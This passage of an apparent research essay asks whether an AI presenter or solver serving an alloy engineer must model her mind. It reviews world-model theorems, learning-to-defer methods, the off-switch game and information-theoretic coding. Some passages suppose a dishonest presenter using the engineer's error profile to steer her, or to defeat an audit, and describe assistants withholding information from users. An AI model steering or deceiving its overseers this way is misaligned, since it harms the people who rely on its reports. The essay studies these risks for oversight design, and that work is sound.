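A presenter that sends the engineer one page, receives her verdict and stops is an agent of this kind. Suppose its goal is to get a yes, and it picks the wording "97% of blades do not crack" over "3% of blades crack". That choice fits her acceptance rates of 40% for the chosen wording's alternative and 70% for the chosen wording, but it would fit rates of 1% and 2%, or 50% and 50%, equally well. The choice shows only that the presenter expects the wording it picked to do at least as well as the other, which is at most one bit of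 information.

Such a ranking is already a small human model, and it can become a larger one. If the presenter has to pick the best page for each of a thousand kinds of engineer, and no single page suits them all, the list of best choices contains a lot of information about engineers. The metallurgist might have supplied that list, or the presenter might have produced it by simulating each engineer in detail. Theorem 2 implies that we can't infer that a one-message presenter has a detailed model just because it chooses well, though it may still have one.

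The engineer's ten questions could fall on either side of this distinction. If the presenter prints all ten on the page, it sends a single message. If it words each question after seeing her previous answer, it has up to ten rounds in which to steer her. The interface is equally thin in both cases, since she reads one page and gives ten answers. Even in the second case the guarantee is weak. Ten trials correspond to a depth of 21, and with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.17, which allows any estimate from 0.33 to 0.67. This calculation favors the theorem, because it uses all ten questions to measure one probability. It also ignores that the checkpoint closes after the tenth answer, which leaves the presenter in a state from which it can reach no other.

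### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the whole state of its environment. A presenter might well randomize between wordings, and it can't see what the engineer believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a similar theorem without either assumption.

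If the agent chooses at random, the inspector notes which alternative it picks more often, but this gives a worse estimate. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't randomize. The theorem also requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

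Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomize. The inspector can offer the presenter a choice between a run of yeses and a run of noes. If the engineer says yes 30% of the time, a single yes has a chance of 0.30, three noes in a row have a chance of 0.34, and four have a chance of 0.24. So a perfect presenter will choose three noes over one yes, but one yes over four noes. From these two choices alone, the inspector can tell that the engineer's chance of saying yes is between 0.28 and 0.32.

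The result about hidden states matters more here, because the engineer's beliefs are hidden. Cifuentes proved that the bound for random agents still holds when the agent only partly observes the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but it is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the true states. To choose well between two such goals, the agent must know the true probabilities. After this first choice, it can act at random and may reach the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

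The presenter can observe the engineer's tick, but not her understanding that a simulation is unreliable above some temperature. If the builders want only ticks, the presenter may need to know when she ticks, but the theorem gives no reason to think it must know why. If they want it to be able to bring about real understanding, the theorem's requirement for knowledge of her mind becomes relevant. The more honest purpose therefore brings the presenter closer to needing a knowledge model.

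Cifuentes's proof also assumes no penalty for delay. Random action eventually reaches the required states, so an agent with unlimited time loses nothing by acting randomly. Cifuentes notes that adding a penalty might make the theorem false. The builders of a thin interface care about delay, because the engineer has time for only one page and ten questions.

### Does the engineer fit the assumptions?

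Even with unlimited time, the engineer wouldn't be much like the environments in these theorems, because she learns. Once she has read that hafnium is hard to buy, no later page can return her to the state of never having read it. Both papers assume that every state is reachable from every other, and the proofs use this to repeat the same trial many times. With her there may be only one trial. If the formula still applied, one trial would mean a depth of 3, and for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the bound on the error would be 0.53, which is worse than the maximum error of 0.5 from guessing 0.5 without looking at the presenter.

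Leaving her memory out of the description of her state might avoid this, but then the probabilities are no longer constant, because the same page may persuade her on Monday and bore her on Friday. Including her memory may make them constant again, but then she never returns to an earlier state.

A company with many engineers could give each page to someone who hasn't seen it before. The trials would then be repeatable, and the probabilities would describe engineers in general. So a presenter that serves thousands of people is closer to the theorem's assumptions than one that serves a single engineer for years. What it had to learn would also apply to people it had never served.

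The assumption about goals is just as demanding. The presenter must be competent at a whole family of goals, including getting at most seven yeses out of ten. A builder who wants the engineer to reach sound verdicts has no reason to make the presenter good at producing a chosen number of yeses. A presenter that pursues one fixed goal is outside the theorem, even if it talks to her for a hundred rounds. This is only partly reassuring, because Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably support the same conclusion. Builders can get firmer protection by limiting what the presenter can do. If it has only three page templates, the theorem implies at most a model of how she responds to those three.

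The solver is a different case, because the theorem concerns only the environment in which an agent pursues its goals. If the solver can reach any feasible combination of density and strength its users request, through long sequences of simulated heat treatments, the theorem implies that it has a model of simulated metals. The engineer isn't part of that environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that the solver knows anything about her, however good it becomes at metallurgy.

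The builders could put her into the solver's environment without intending to. Suppose they give the solver the goal of getting a bar of the new alloy cast, and the foundry casts nothing without her approval. The solver then needs her approval to succeed, even though she isn't part of the stated goal. If it becomes good at many such goals over many batches, it has to predict her reactions, among other things. To keep her out, the builders have to give it goals that it can achieve entirely within the simulator, and leave the casting to somebody else.

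## Can a system decide when and what to ask without modelling the person it asks?

A system can choose good questions while knowing almost nothing about the person who answers them, as long as her answers are true and the list of possibilities is short. Dana Angluin proved an early result of this kind in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). A learner must identify an unknown set of sequences by questioning a teacher. In the alloy company, these might be the heat-treatment schedules that the foundry can carry out, written as sequences of heating, holding and quenching. The learner may ask whether a particular schedule belongs to the set. It may also propose a complete rule, which the teacher must either confirm or correct by naming a schedule that the rule gets wrong. If a machine with finitely many states can recognise the set, the learner always finds it, and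 the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The learner knows only that the teacher tells the truth, and it chooses each question by what the earlier answers have left open.

### Questions that halve the candidates

An engineer with one page and ten yes/no answers can't check a complete rule, but she can answer questions about single cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, a coding assistant that relies on such questions. The user describes a function in a sentence or two. A language model then writes several candidate programs and several tests, each of which states what the function should return for one input. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

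s = min(p, f) / max(p, f),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the candidates agree. The user sees the test with the highest score and replies that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the input makes no sense. TiCoder deletes the candidates that contradict her and picks another test.

In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for a program that returns the shared elements of two lists. The candidate programs handle repeated elements differently, so TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. She says no, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. The score doesn't refer to the user, so this part of TiCoder needs only the channel facts.

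Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers, most of them from academia, each complete three tasks with three different assistants. In each task, the programmer had to pick the only correct program out of five. The simplest assistant displayed all five at once. Another first asked whether each of two tests should pass or fail, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. A third hid the output in each test and asked the programmer to supply it. Average correctness scores were 0.40 with no questions, 0.84 with pass-or-fail questions and 0.64 with supplied outputs, though only the improvement to 0.84 was statistically significant. Programmers also reported a lower mental load with both kinds of question. Two short answers therefore helped a great deal, but the researchers had made sure that the correct program was on the list and that each test would eliminate one or two of the wrong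 ones.

The alloy presenter could work the same way. Suppose the metallurgist has left ten points of the specification open, such as whether the alloy must be weldable by hand and whether it may contain cobalt. If each point can go either way, there are 1,024 candidate specifications. The engineer's first answer leaves 512, her second leaves 256, and her tenth leaves one. If the points didn't split the candidates evenly, the presenter could look for an alloy that meets half of the remaining specifications and ask her about it.

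The system then has a specification that lets it predict whether she would accept an alloy she has never seen. This is a narrow value model, level 4 on the scale, although the system began at level 0. Any system that takes instructions acquires something like it, because instructions describe what somebody wants. In this case, however, the system could choose good questions without already having a model, contrary to the objection.

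### When some of the answers are wrong

Halving works only if every answer is right. If each of the engineer's ten answers has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that a single wrong answer makes TiCoder delete every valid program.

A system can guard against wrong answers without knowing which ones are likely to be wrong, but it needs more questions to do so. Suppose it asks the engineer ten yes-or-no questions and knows only that she will get at most one wrong. Each specification is then compatible with eleven sequences of answers, one with no mistake and ten with one. There are only 1,024 possible sequences, so they can distinguish at most 1,024/11, or 93, specifications. If the system knew that only her answer about salt air was doubtful, it could leave that point to a laboratory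 test and distinguish 512 specifications with the other nine answers. A system can therefore ask questions without an error profile, but having one is very useful when it can ask so few.

How a question is asked also affects how likely the answer is to be right. One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct output is 0. Every programmer agreed when the assistant proposed 0 and asked whether it was right, but when it asked them for the output, half gave 0 and half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues add that the programmers might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. TiCoder's score depends only on how a test divides the programs, so it can't reflect this effect. A presenter that chose the wording most likely to produce a true answer would need an influence model. Alternatively,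 the metallurgist could test several wordings on engineers and print the best one on the form.

Even a system that doesn't try to correct mistakes has to assume something about the person. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host, Daniel Filan, asked Shah how anyone could tell a person who acts perfectly on her preferences from a person with the opposite preferences who always does the worst thing for them. Shah agreed that behaviour can't separate them without further assumptions. An engineer who answered every question backwards would look like an honest one who wanted a different alloy. Halving avoids the problem by assuming honesty and competence, which the builders can write in as a fixed rule. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead proposes modelling what evaluators believe about the system's behaviour, to interpret their feedback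 better when those beliefs are wrong. For the alloy machine, that would mean deliberately adding a knowledge model.

### Where the other 990 bits come from

Ten questions were enough for the alloy specification because somebody had already reduced it to ten open points. In his comments on *Thoughts on Human Models*, Shah argued that it takes many bits of information to select the behaviour people want from everything a system could do. If the specification had a thousand open yes/no points, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions of it. Ten yes/no answers would supply at most ten bits, so at least 990 would have to come from somewhere else.

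Some of the information can come from the written specification, if the metallurgist settles a few hundred points in advance. Some can come from the domain, since physics rules out any specification that no metal can meet. The rest would have to come from a prior about what people want, which is a set of expectations the system has before anyone tells it anything. A system with this prior would not need to be told that a blade shouldn't poison the people who handle it. Of these sources, only the prior is a model of people inside the system.

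The count of 990 applies only if exactly one candidate is acceptable. If the engineer would accept one specification in every thousand, about ten bits are enough in principle to find one, however many candidates there are. The number of bits needed depends on how many of the open points anybody cares about. When the request is for the lightest metal that survives a given stress at a given temperature, physics settles most of the open points. In a plan for a city's transit system, many more of them concern people, and a domain-restricted system would have to get the answer to each of those from a person.

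TiCoder gets most of its information about the intended program from a prior. Because its language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, it can narrow all possible programs to a handful that a person might plausibly have meant. Choosing questions from there requires no human model, but the questions are useful only because the language model, which does contain information about people, has already shortened the list. A domain-restricted solver would have to produce its shortlist without that help.

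A prior about people in general achieves little without questions, though. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 100 software projects based on real paid jobs. Each agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client over unlimited rounds before building. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Both models have learned a lot about what people want from software, but they could not infer what a particular client wanted, including details such as how to start the program.

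These results favour written specifications and questions over guessing. They are weaker evidence that a system could manage without a human model, because the agents also used what they had learned from people to understand the request and think of questions. The clients were also unusually reliable, because a supervising program checked every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent received it. Even so, the agents misunderstood some of what the clients told them, and gave wrong answers about 2.8–6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

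### What a question is worth

An even split tells the presenter how much a question will reduce the list, but not whether the reduction matters. Decision theorists measure this by the *value of information*, which is how much better the system expects to do with the answer than without it. For a question q,

V(q) = Σ P(y|q) max E[U(a) | q, y] − max E[U(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, each maximum is over the available actions a, and U(a) is how good the result of a would be. The question is worth asking if V(q) is greater than the cost of asking it. The probability of each answer is

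P(y|q) = Σ P(y|q, θ) P(θ),

where θ is whatever the question is about and the sum runs over its possible values.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the blades will operate in salt air, and the presenter can ask the engineer whether they will. Alloy A earns the company $10 million away from salt air but loses $20 million in it, and alloy B earns $4 million either way. Without asking, the system should choose B, because A earns only $1 million on average. If the engineer always knows the answer, the system can choose A when she says no and B when she says yes, for an average of $8.2 million, so the question is worth $4.2 million. If she is right 80% of the time, it is worth about $1.9 million. If she is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because B remains the better choice even after she says no.

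Beliefs about the judge enter the formula through P(y|q, θ), the chance that she gives answer y to question q when the truth is θ. In this example that is a single number, her reliability about salt air, which belongs to an error profile. P(θ) comes from the domain if θ is a fact about the world, but it is a prior about her wishes if the question is about what she wants. U also contains somebody's values. If the metallurgist hasn't written down the dollar amounts, the system needs a value model to fill them in.

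TiCoder's score leaves out both U and the user's reliability. Two programs that differ in a way nobody cares about still count as a disagreement, and a question about them uses up one of the user's answers. According to *CONTRA* (2026), a related method called ClarifyGPT, which generates questions wherever sampled programs behave differently, asks many unnecessary ones. Language models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* describes a method that filters the questions, and with a limit of five questions it had the best balance between the two kinds of error for all four coding agents tested. A system needs no model of the user to remove questions that the written requirements already answer, but it needs some information about her values to remove a question about a real difference that she doesn't care about.

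### When to ask

A presenter also has to decide which cases it can settle alone. C. K. Chow worked out a rule for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Under this rule, the machine declines a case whenever the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad declining is compared with making an error. A machine can follow the rule without any information about whoever receives the cases it declines.

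Chow's rule works well if the person is equally good at all the decisions. Otherwise it can be worse than never asking. Suppose half of the alloy system's decisions concern whether the company can buy enough of some metal, and half concern metal fatigue. The system is right about supply 80% of the time and about fatigue 85% of the time. The engineer is right 70% of the time about supply and 95% about fatigue. If the system asks her only where it is less sure, it will ask about supply, and the overall accuracy will be (70 + 85)/2 = 77.5%. If it never asks or always asks, the accuracy will be 82.5%. If it asks her only about fatigue, where she is better than it is, the accuracy will be (80 + 95)/2 = 87.5%.

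Researchers call the method that finds this last policy *learning to defer*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) sets out a version for numerical predictions. Let h(x) be the system's prediction in case x, M the expert's answer, Y the truth and β(x) the fee for consulting her. The system should defer if

E[(Y − M)² | x] + β(x) < E[(Y − h(x))² | x],

that is, if her expected squared error plus the fee is smaller than its own expected squared error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system from samples of the expert's past decisions.

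In the alloy example, the system needs to know only two percentages about the engineer. They are an error profile (level 2) and contain nothing about what she wants. The system doesn't have to predict her answers either. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) considers experts who have information that the system lacks, and assumes that their predictions usually can't be simulated accurately. A system can still learn which of these experts tend to be right.

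However, a dishonest presenter could use the same percentages to send her the alloys with supply problems, just as it could exploit her blind spot about salt air. The metallurgist could avoid storing the percentages by writing the fixed rule "ask about fatigue, never about supply" into the form, but the rule would fail when a new engineer with different strengths took over.

### Deferring to someone new

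Several recent experiments test systems with experts who weren't in their training data. The method in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few of an expert's past decisions to predict whether she will be right about a new image. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) reports a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods with unfamiliar experts on medical images. But *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* finds that current methods can fail when a new expert's competence differs too much from that of the experts in training. It attributes the failures to designs that tie what the system learns to particular categories. Similarly, a presenter trained with engineers who all understood fatigue might keep sending fatigue questions to one who didn't.

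A system can need only a little information about each expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that doesn't train a deferral policy. For each case, the system works out a set of answers that probably includes the right one, and if several remain, it picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. This method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations than learned policies, but it still needed some, and the paper leaves the case of no prior assessments to future work. Learning about the experts also helps a system choose among them. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a system that did so consulted substantially more accurate experts than a simple baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever its confidence fell below 0.5. The experts were three groups of human labels, to which the researchers had added errors so that each group was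 knowledgeable about only four of ten image categories.

Researchers can score experts in these experiments because each image has a correct label, but there is no correct label for whether an easier weld is worth 2% more weight. If the company has left that choice to the engineer, her considered answer is the standard, and the system can't be more accurate than she is. So Chow's rule does hold for questions of value, and the system should ask whenever it is unsure. But a system with no prior about her wishes is unsure about all of them. It has to pick ten questions, and to pick well it needs information about which answers would matter most to her.

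### An assistant with private information

So far, either the system or the engineer could make each decision alone. But often each knows something the other doesn't. Researchers study this with the *off-switch game*, in which an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it should act, and both receive the same payoff. In the original version, the person knows everything the assistant knows, and an assistant that is unsure what she wants does best to wait for her decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when the assistant knows something the person doesn't.

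In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to work only on the old system or only on the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running code that matches the system scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running code for the new system on the old one crashes the computer and scores -5, running code for the old system on the new one fails harmlessly and scores -1, and not running the code scores 0.

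If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code she has. On the old system, running it would earn −1 on average, so she cancels. On the new system, it would earn 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average payoff over the four situations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant gets a better result by deferring less, even though the user is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

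To find this policy, the assistant must work out what the user will do on each system. Garber and colleagues assume that both players know the structure of the game, including what each can observe and how much each outcome is worth. The assistant therefore starts with a small model of what the user knows and the payoffs she cares about. As with the metallurgist's form, a designer could do this reasoning in advance and give the assistant only the rule "run old code, ask about new code".

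A rule like this can become outdated when the person learns more, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. In another version of the example, the user first knows only part of her version number, and the assistant should ask about both types of code it might have written. Once she knows the full number, it should ask about one type and run the other without asking. She can now infer from being asked which type she has, so the code runs in every situation except the one where running it would lose 5. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, although the assistant defers less.

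At two extremes, the assistant doesn't need to work out how the user will decide. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her and lose nothing. If she can tell it everything she has observed, it never needs to wait for her. One page is far too short to report everything the solver has observed when it has simulated millions of alloys. Ten yes/no answers can convey everything the engineer has observed only if her relevant knowledge comes down to at most 1,024 possibilities. A thin interface will usually fall between these extremes, where the best policy depends on what each side knows. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty, whereas each question to the engineer uses up one of her ten answers.

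### When deployed agents ask

AI agents already decide when and what to ask while they write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to request missing credentials or access in 12%. The agent can ask for a password knowing only that the user has one. Its tendency to ask more often on harder tasks fits Chow's rule, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data don't show whether the agent considers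 how likely the user is to know the answer.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, a much smaller share than Anthropic had found. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Not every correction means the agent should have asked, since fixing a result may be quicker than answering questions beforehand. But asking too little is less of a problem for these agents because their users can interrupt, whereas the engineer at a thin interface can only answer what the presenter puts to her.

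*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of one person working with coding agents to make low-level code run faster, suggests how much a system could miss under that restriction. The agents asked the user 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The large improvements all came after questions he asked them, which either sent the work to a different part of the system or rejected a limit that an agent had claimed. None came after he supplied missing information. The agents could have made the decisive measurements at any time, but nothing had prompted them to. This is only one project, but the difficulty applies to any method that chooses questions by dividing a list of candidates, because it never asks about a candidate that isn't on the list. A presenter with a good model of the engineer might predict what she would have asked. Without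 one, it could use its tenth question to ask whether it has overlooked anything, but a yes wouldn't identify what it had overlooked.

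## Can a system choose what to show without knowing what the reader knows?

The presenter could rely less on its ten questions if the engineer could see from the page what the questions had missed. But the page has room for perhaps thirty facts. If she learned twenty of them in her first year of work, most of the page is wasted, and it seems that only a model of what she already knows could prevent this.

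Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, builds this dependence on the reader into the definition of a good summary. He treats a text as a collection of small pieces of information, each of which takes up some share of the text. A good summary repeats itself little, resembles its source, and contains what the reader doesn't already know. He calls the last quality informativeness and defines it as

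Inf(S,K) = −Σ S(i) log₂ K(i),

where S(i) is the share of piece i in the summary and K(i) is how strongly the reader already has it in mind, scaled so that all the K(i) add up to 1. A summary scores well if it gives its space to pieces with a low K. From a few further requirements, Peyrard derives the share that each piece should ideally have. In the simplest version it is proportional to D(i)/K(i), where D(i) is the share of piece i in the source.

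Suppose the solver's reports are 50% about metal fatigue, 30% about the supply of hafnium and 20% about corrosion in salt air, and the engineer's K for these subjects is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios of share to K are 0.71, 1.5 and 2, so the page should be 17% about fatigue, 36% about hafnium and 47% about corrosion. Corrosion gets the most space, even though the solver discusses it least, because the engineer knows so little about it.

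A presenter that knows nothing about the reader has no reason to give one piece a higher K than another, so with n pieces, each K(i) is 1/n. Informativeness is then log₂ n for every summary and can't be used to choose between them. Under Peyrard's definition, the best summary now just copies the proportions of the source without repetition. The ideal shares go back to 50%, 30% and 20%, and half the page is about fatigue, which the reader already understands.

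K can also be set between these extremes. Peyrard suggests estimating what people on average consider known, either in general or within one field, and earlier researchers used a large random collection of news articles for a similar purpose. A domain-restricted presenter could use metallurgy textbooks and give a high K to whatever appears in all of them. This would be a rough model of what engineers know, since textbooks contain what engineers have studied, but the builders could make it entirely from technical material. It wouldn't reveal that this particular engineer is wrong about hafnium.

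Peyrard's experiments suggest only a modest benefit from knowing what someone has read. He scored summaries by 57 programs in one competition and 55 in another, then compared his rankings with those of human assessors. In one task, the programs had to summarize ten new documents for a reader who had already seen ten earlier ones, so he based K on the words in the earlier documents. His full score had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the assessors' ratings, compared with 0.19 for resemblance to the source alone, which ignores the reader. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) The full score also penalizes repetition, which may explain some of the difference. But he represented each text by its word counts and chose K, in his words, "rather arbitrarily", so a better K might have helped more.

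### Leaving out what she knows without knowing what it is

A theorem by David Slepian and Jack Wolf shows that a sender can sometimes leave out what the reader knows without first finding out what that is. Pradhan, Kusuma and Ramchandran (2002) explain the theorem with a small example in *Distributed Compression in a Dense Microsensor Network*. They wanted cheap sensors with overlapping readings to save energy by sending less, without first comparing their readings.

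In the alloy search, suppose an alloy has passed or failed each of three simulated tests, for fatigue, creep (slow stretching in the heat) and corrosion. The engineer has results from an earlier simulation, and at most one of the three is wrong. If the presenter could see her results, it would only have to report which one to change, if any. There are four possibilities, so this takes two bits. Two bits are still enough if the presenter can't see her results, because it can report whether the first two new results match and whether the last two match.

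| First two results | Last two results | What the true results could be |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | pass, pass, pass or fail, fail, fail |
| Different | Same | pass, fail, fail or fail, pass, pass |
| Different | Different | pass, fail, pass or fail, pass, fail |
| Same | Different | pass, pass, fail or fail, fail, pass |

The two possibilities in each row differ in all three places. Her copy differs from the truth in at most one place, so the truth is always the possibility closer to her copy. Suppose the true results are pass-fail-pass and her copy has three passes. The presenter reports "different, different". Of the two possibilities in that row, pass-fail-pass differs from her copy in one place and fail-pass-fail in two, so she concludes that the alloy failed the creep test. The report lets her correct her copy even though the presenter doesn't know it contains a mistake.

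The theorem extends this to long sequences of data. If the sender knows how closely the reader's data are related to its own, it can in principle compress its message as much as if it could see her data. Pradhan and colleagues note that, in theory, the sender needs only one number, the amount of uncertainty about the message that her data leave.

For the presenter, this number is a limit on how wrong the engineer can be. It is less informative than an error profile because it doesn't show where she is wrong or what she believes. But the limit has to be right. If two results in her copy are wrong, the same procedure will leave her with all three wrong.

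The engineer also has to do more work to read the message. She can't interpret "different, different" without a copy of the earlier results, and she would need a computer to decode a message covering thousands of results. More importantly, the method delivers all of the solver's results, whether or not she needs them. The presenter can save space on what she already knows, but it still has to leave out most of what she doesn't know, and to do that it needs some idea of what matters to her.

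### Readers with different expectations

The engineer may also misunderstand a page because she expects it to say something else. "Cracks at the root" could mean the root of the blade, where it joins the hub, or the root of a weld. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues ask how short a message can be when the sender doesn't know exactly what the reader expects.

They let p(m) be the probability that the sender gives to message m before choosing it, and q(m) the probability that the reader gives it. The sender doesn't know q. It knows only a number α such that, for every message, neither probability is more than α times the other. A larger α allows for a broader audience. Both parties have a dictionary that lists the possible meanings of each expression, and the reader always picks the meaning she finds most probable. The sender uses the shortest expression for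 which the intended meaning is more than α² times as probable, by its own estimate, as any other meaning. The reader must then choose correctly, because for any other meaning m′

q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α p(m′) ≥ q(m′).

Suppose the presenter gives a 45% probability to the blade and 5% to the weld, and spreads the remaining 50% over other things it might report. The blade is then nine times as probable as the weld. With α = 2 the ratio has to exceed 4, so "cracks at the root" is clear enough. With α = 4 the ratio has to exceed 16, so the presenter must write "cracks at the root of the blade". It makes this choice without finding out which root the engineer would think of first.

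On average, the message takes at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where H(p) is roughly what it would take if both had the same expectations. Even if their probabilities might differ by a factor of α = 1,000, not knowing the reader's expectations adds only about 22 bits. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that no method that is always understood can do much better in every case. If the reader may misunderstand 1% of messages, the overhead in this example falls to about 18 bits. If she can reply to tell the sender when to stop, it falls to at most about 10 bits, but an engineer who can give only ten answers has few to spare for such replies.

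A page of text holds thousands of bits, so 20 bits is only a few letters. The real limit on the presenter is the shared dictionary. If the engineer has never met the term "stress rupture", her dictionary has no entry for it, and no value of α will make the page clear to her. Giving every expression only one meaning, whatever the context, would also make messages longer. With a million possible messages, Juba and colleagues' result implies that such a scheme would need about 19 bits for at least one message, even if both parties were certain to expect it. They also point out that some misunderstandings are worse than others, whereas their own scheme treats them all alike. To add words only where a mistake would be serious, the presenter would need to know what the engineer will do with the information.

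### Teaching a stranger

The presenter could use the page to show the engineer a pattern, such as which alloys crack in the heat, instead of facts about one alloy. If she learns the pattern from a few examples, she can judge alloys that the page doesn't mention. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues study how many examples a teacher has to show when it doesn't know how the learner thinks.

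If the teacher does know, a few examples may be enough. Suppose the engineer assumes that alloys crack above some level of sulphur, and only needs to learn what that level is. The teacher can show her the sound alloy with the most sulphur and the cracked alloy with the least. She will then classify every alloy in the collection correctly, however large the collection is.

Now suppose that she looks at one of 50 measurements, and the teacher doesn't know which. Any of the 50 would work as a basis for the rule, but each has its own pair of borderline alloys. Dasgupta and colleagues in effect construct a collection of 100 alloys, each borderline for exactly one measurement. If the teacher leaves one out, a learner who relies on the measurement for which it is borderline can agree with every example she has seen and still get that alloy wrong. So the teacher must show all 100, although two would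 be enough if it knew her measurement. A second construction gives the same result for learners who look at the same measurements but have different exceptions in mind. The researchers conclude that, in general, a teacher that can't interact with an unknown learner does no better than one that picks examples at random.

With interaction, the teacher can set a quiz after each batch of examples. It makes a note of every case that the learner gets wrong, gives these cases more weight, and picks new examples by a random rule that favours those with high weights. Let t be the smallest number of examples that would have been enough for a teacher who knew the learner's way of thinking, |X| the number of cases, and |H| the number of rules the learner might consider. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure finishes within a known number of rounds, and the average number of examples is at most

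(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With t = 2, a million cases, about a million possible rules and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 690 examples instead of a million. For the collection of 100 alloys, the bound is about 113, which is more than the whole collection, so there is an advantage only when there is a lot to teach.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried the procedure on machine-learning programs. On one artificial set of 4,000 points, 19 examples in five batches brought a program to within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. On a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, another program needed 4,445 examples. In both cases the teacher had no access to the program's inner workings.

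The teacher learns from the quizzes where the learner goes wrong, but not which measurement she relies on or why. In the scale's terms, it acquires an error profile and can do without a knowledge model. An error profile is enough to defeat an audit. The teacher in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) goes further. It sets exams to estimate the learner's internal state, then uses the estimate to speed up the learning.

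The quizzes also have to be very long. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must either quiz her on each case or show it to her, since she might have an exception in mind for any case the teacher skipped. They consider the procedure better suited to machines than to people. In a variant, the learner may answer "unsure", and the teacher explains only those cases. This would not help the engineer much with hafnium, because she is sure that it is easy to buy.

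### When a helpful assistant hides things

A presenter that shared the engineer's goals completely might still sometimes show her less than it could. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found such cases in games where a person and an assistant receive the same payoff, neither necessarily sees everything, and only the person knows what she wants. The assistant *interferes* with her observations if it takes an action that leaves her with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

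An assistant with no information of its own never has to interfere, provided the person plays as well as possible. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a computer that doesn't record error messages, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without error messages, she won't run it and scores 0, because running it would score −0.5 on average. The assistant does best to turn the messages on first, because she then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average score rises to 0.5.

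Private information can change this. Suppose a user asks for a list of a program's available versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can delete lines from the list. The best it can do is delete the versions that won't work, so that she chooses from the rest. Similarly, the presenter might leave out alloys it knows the foundry can't cast. All it has to know about the engineer is that she wants an alloy the foundry can cast and will choose from the ones on the page.

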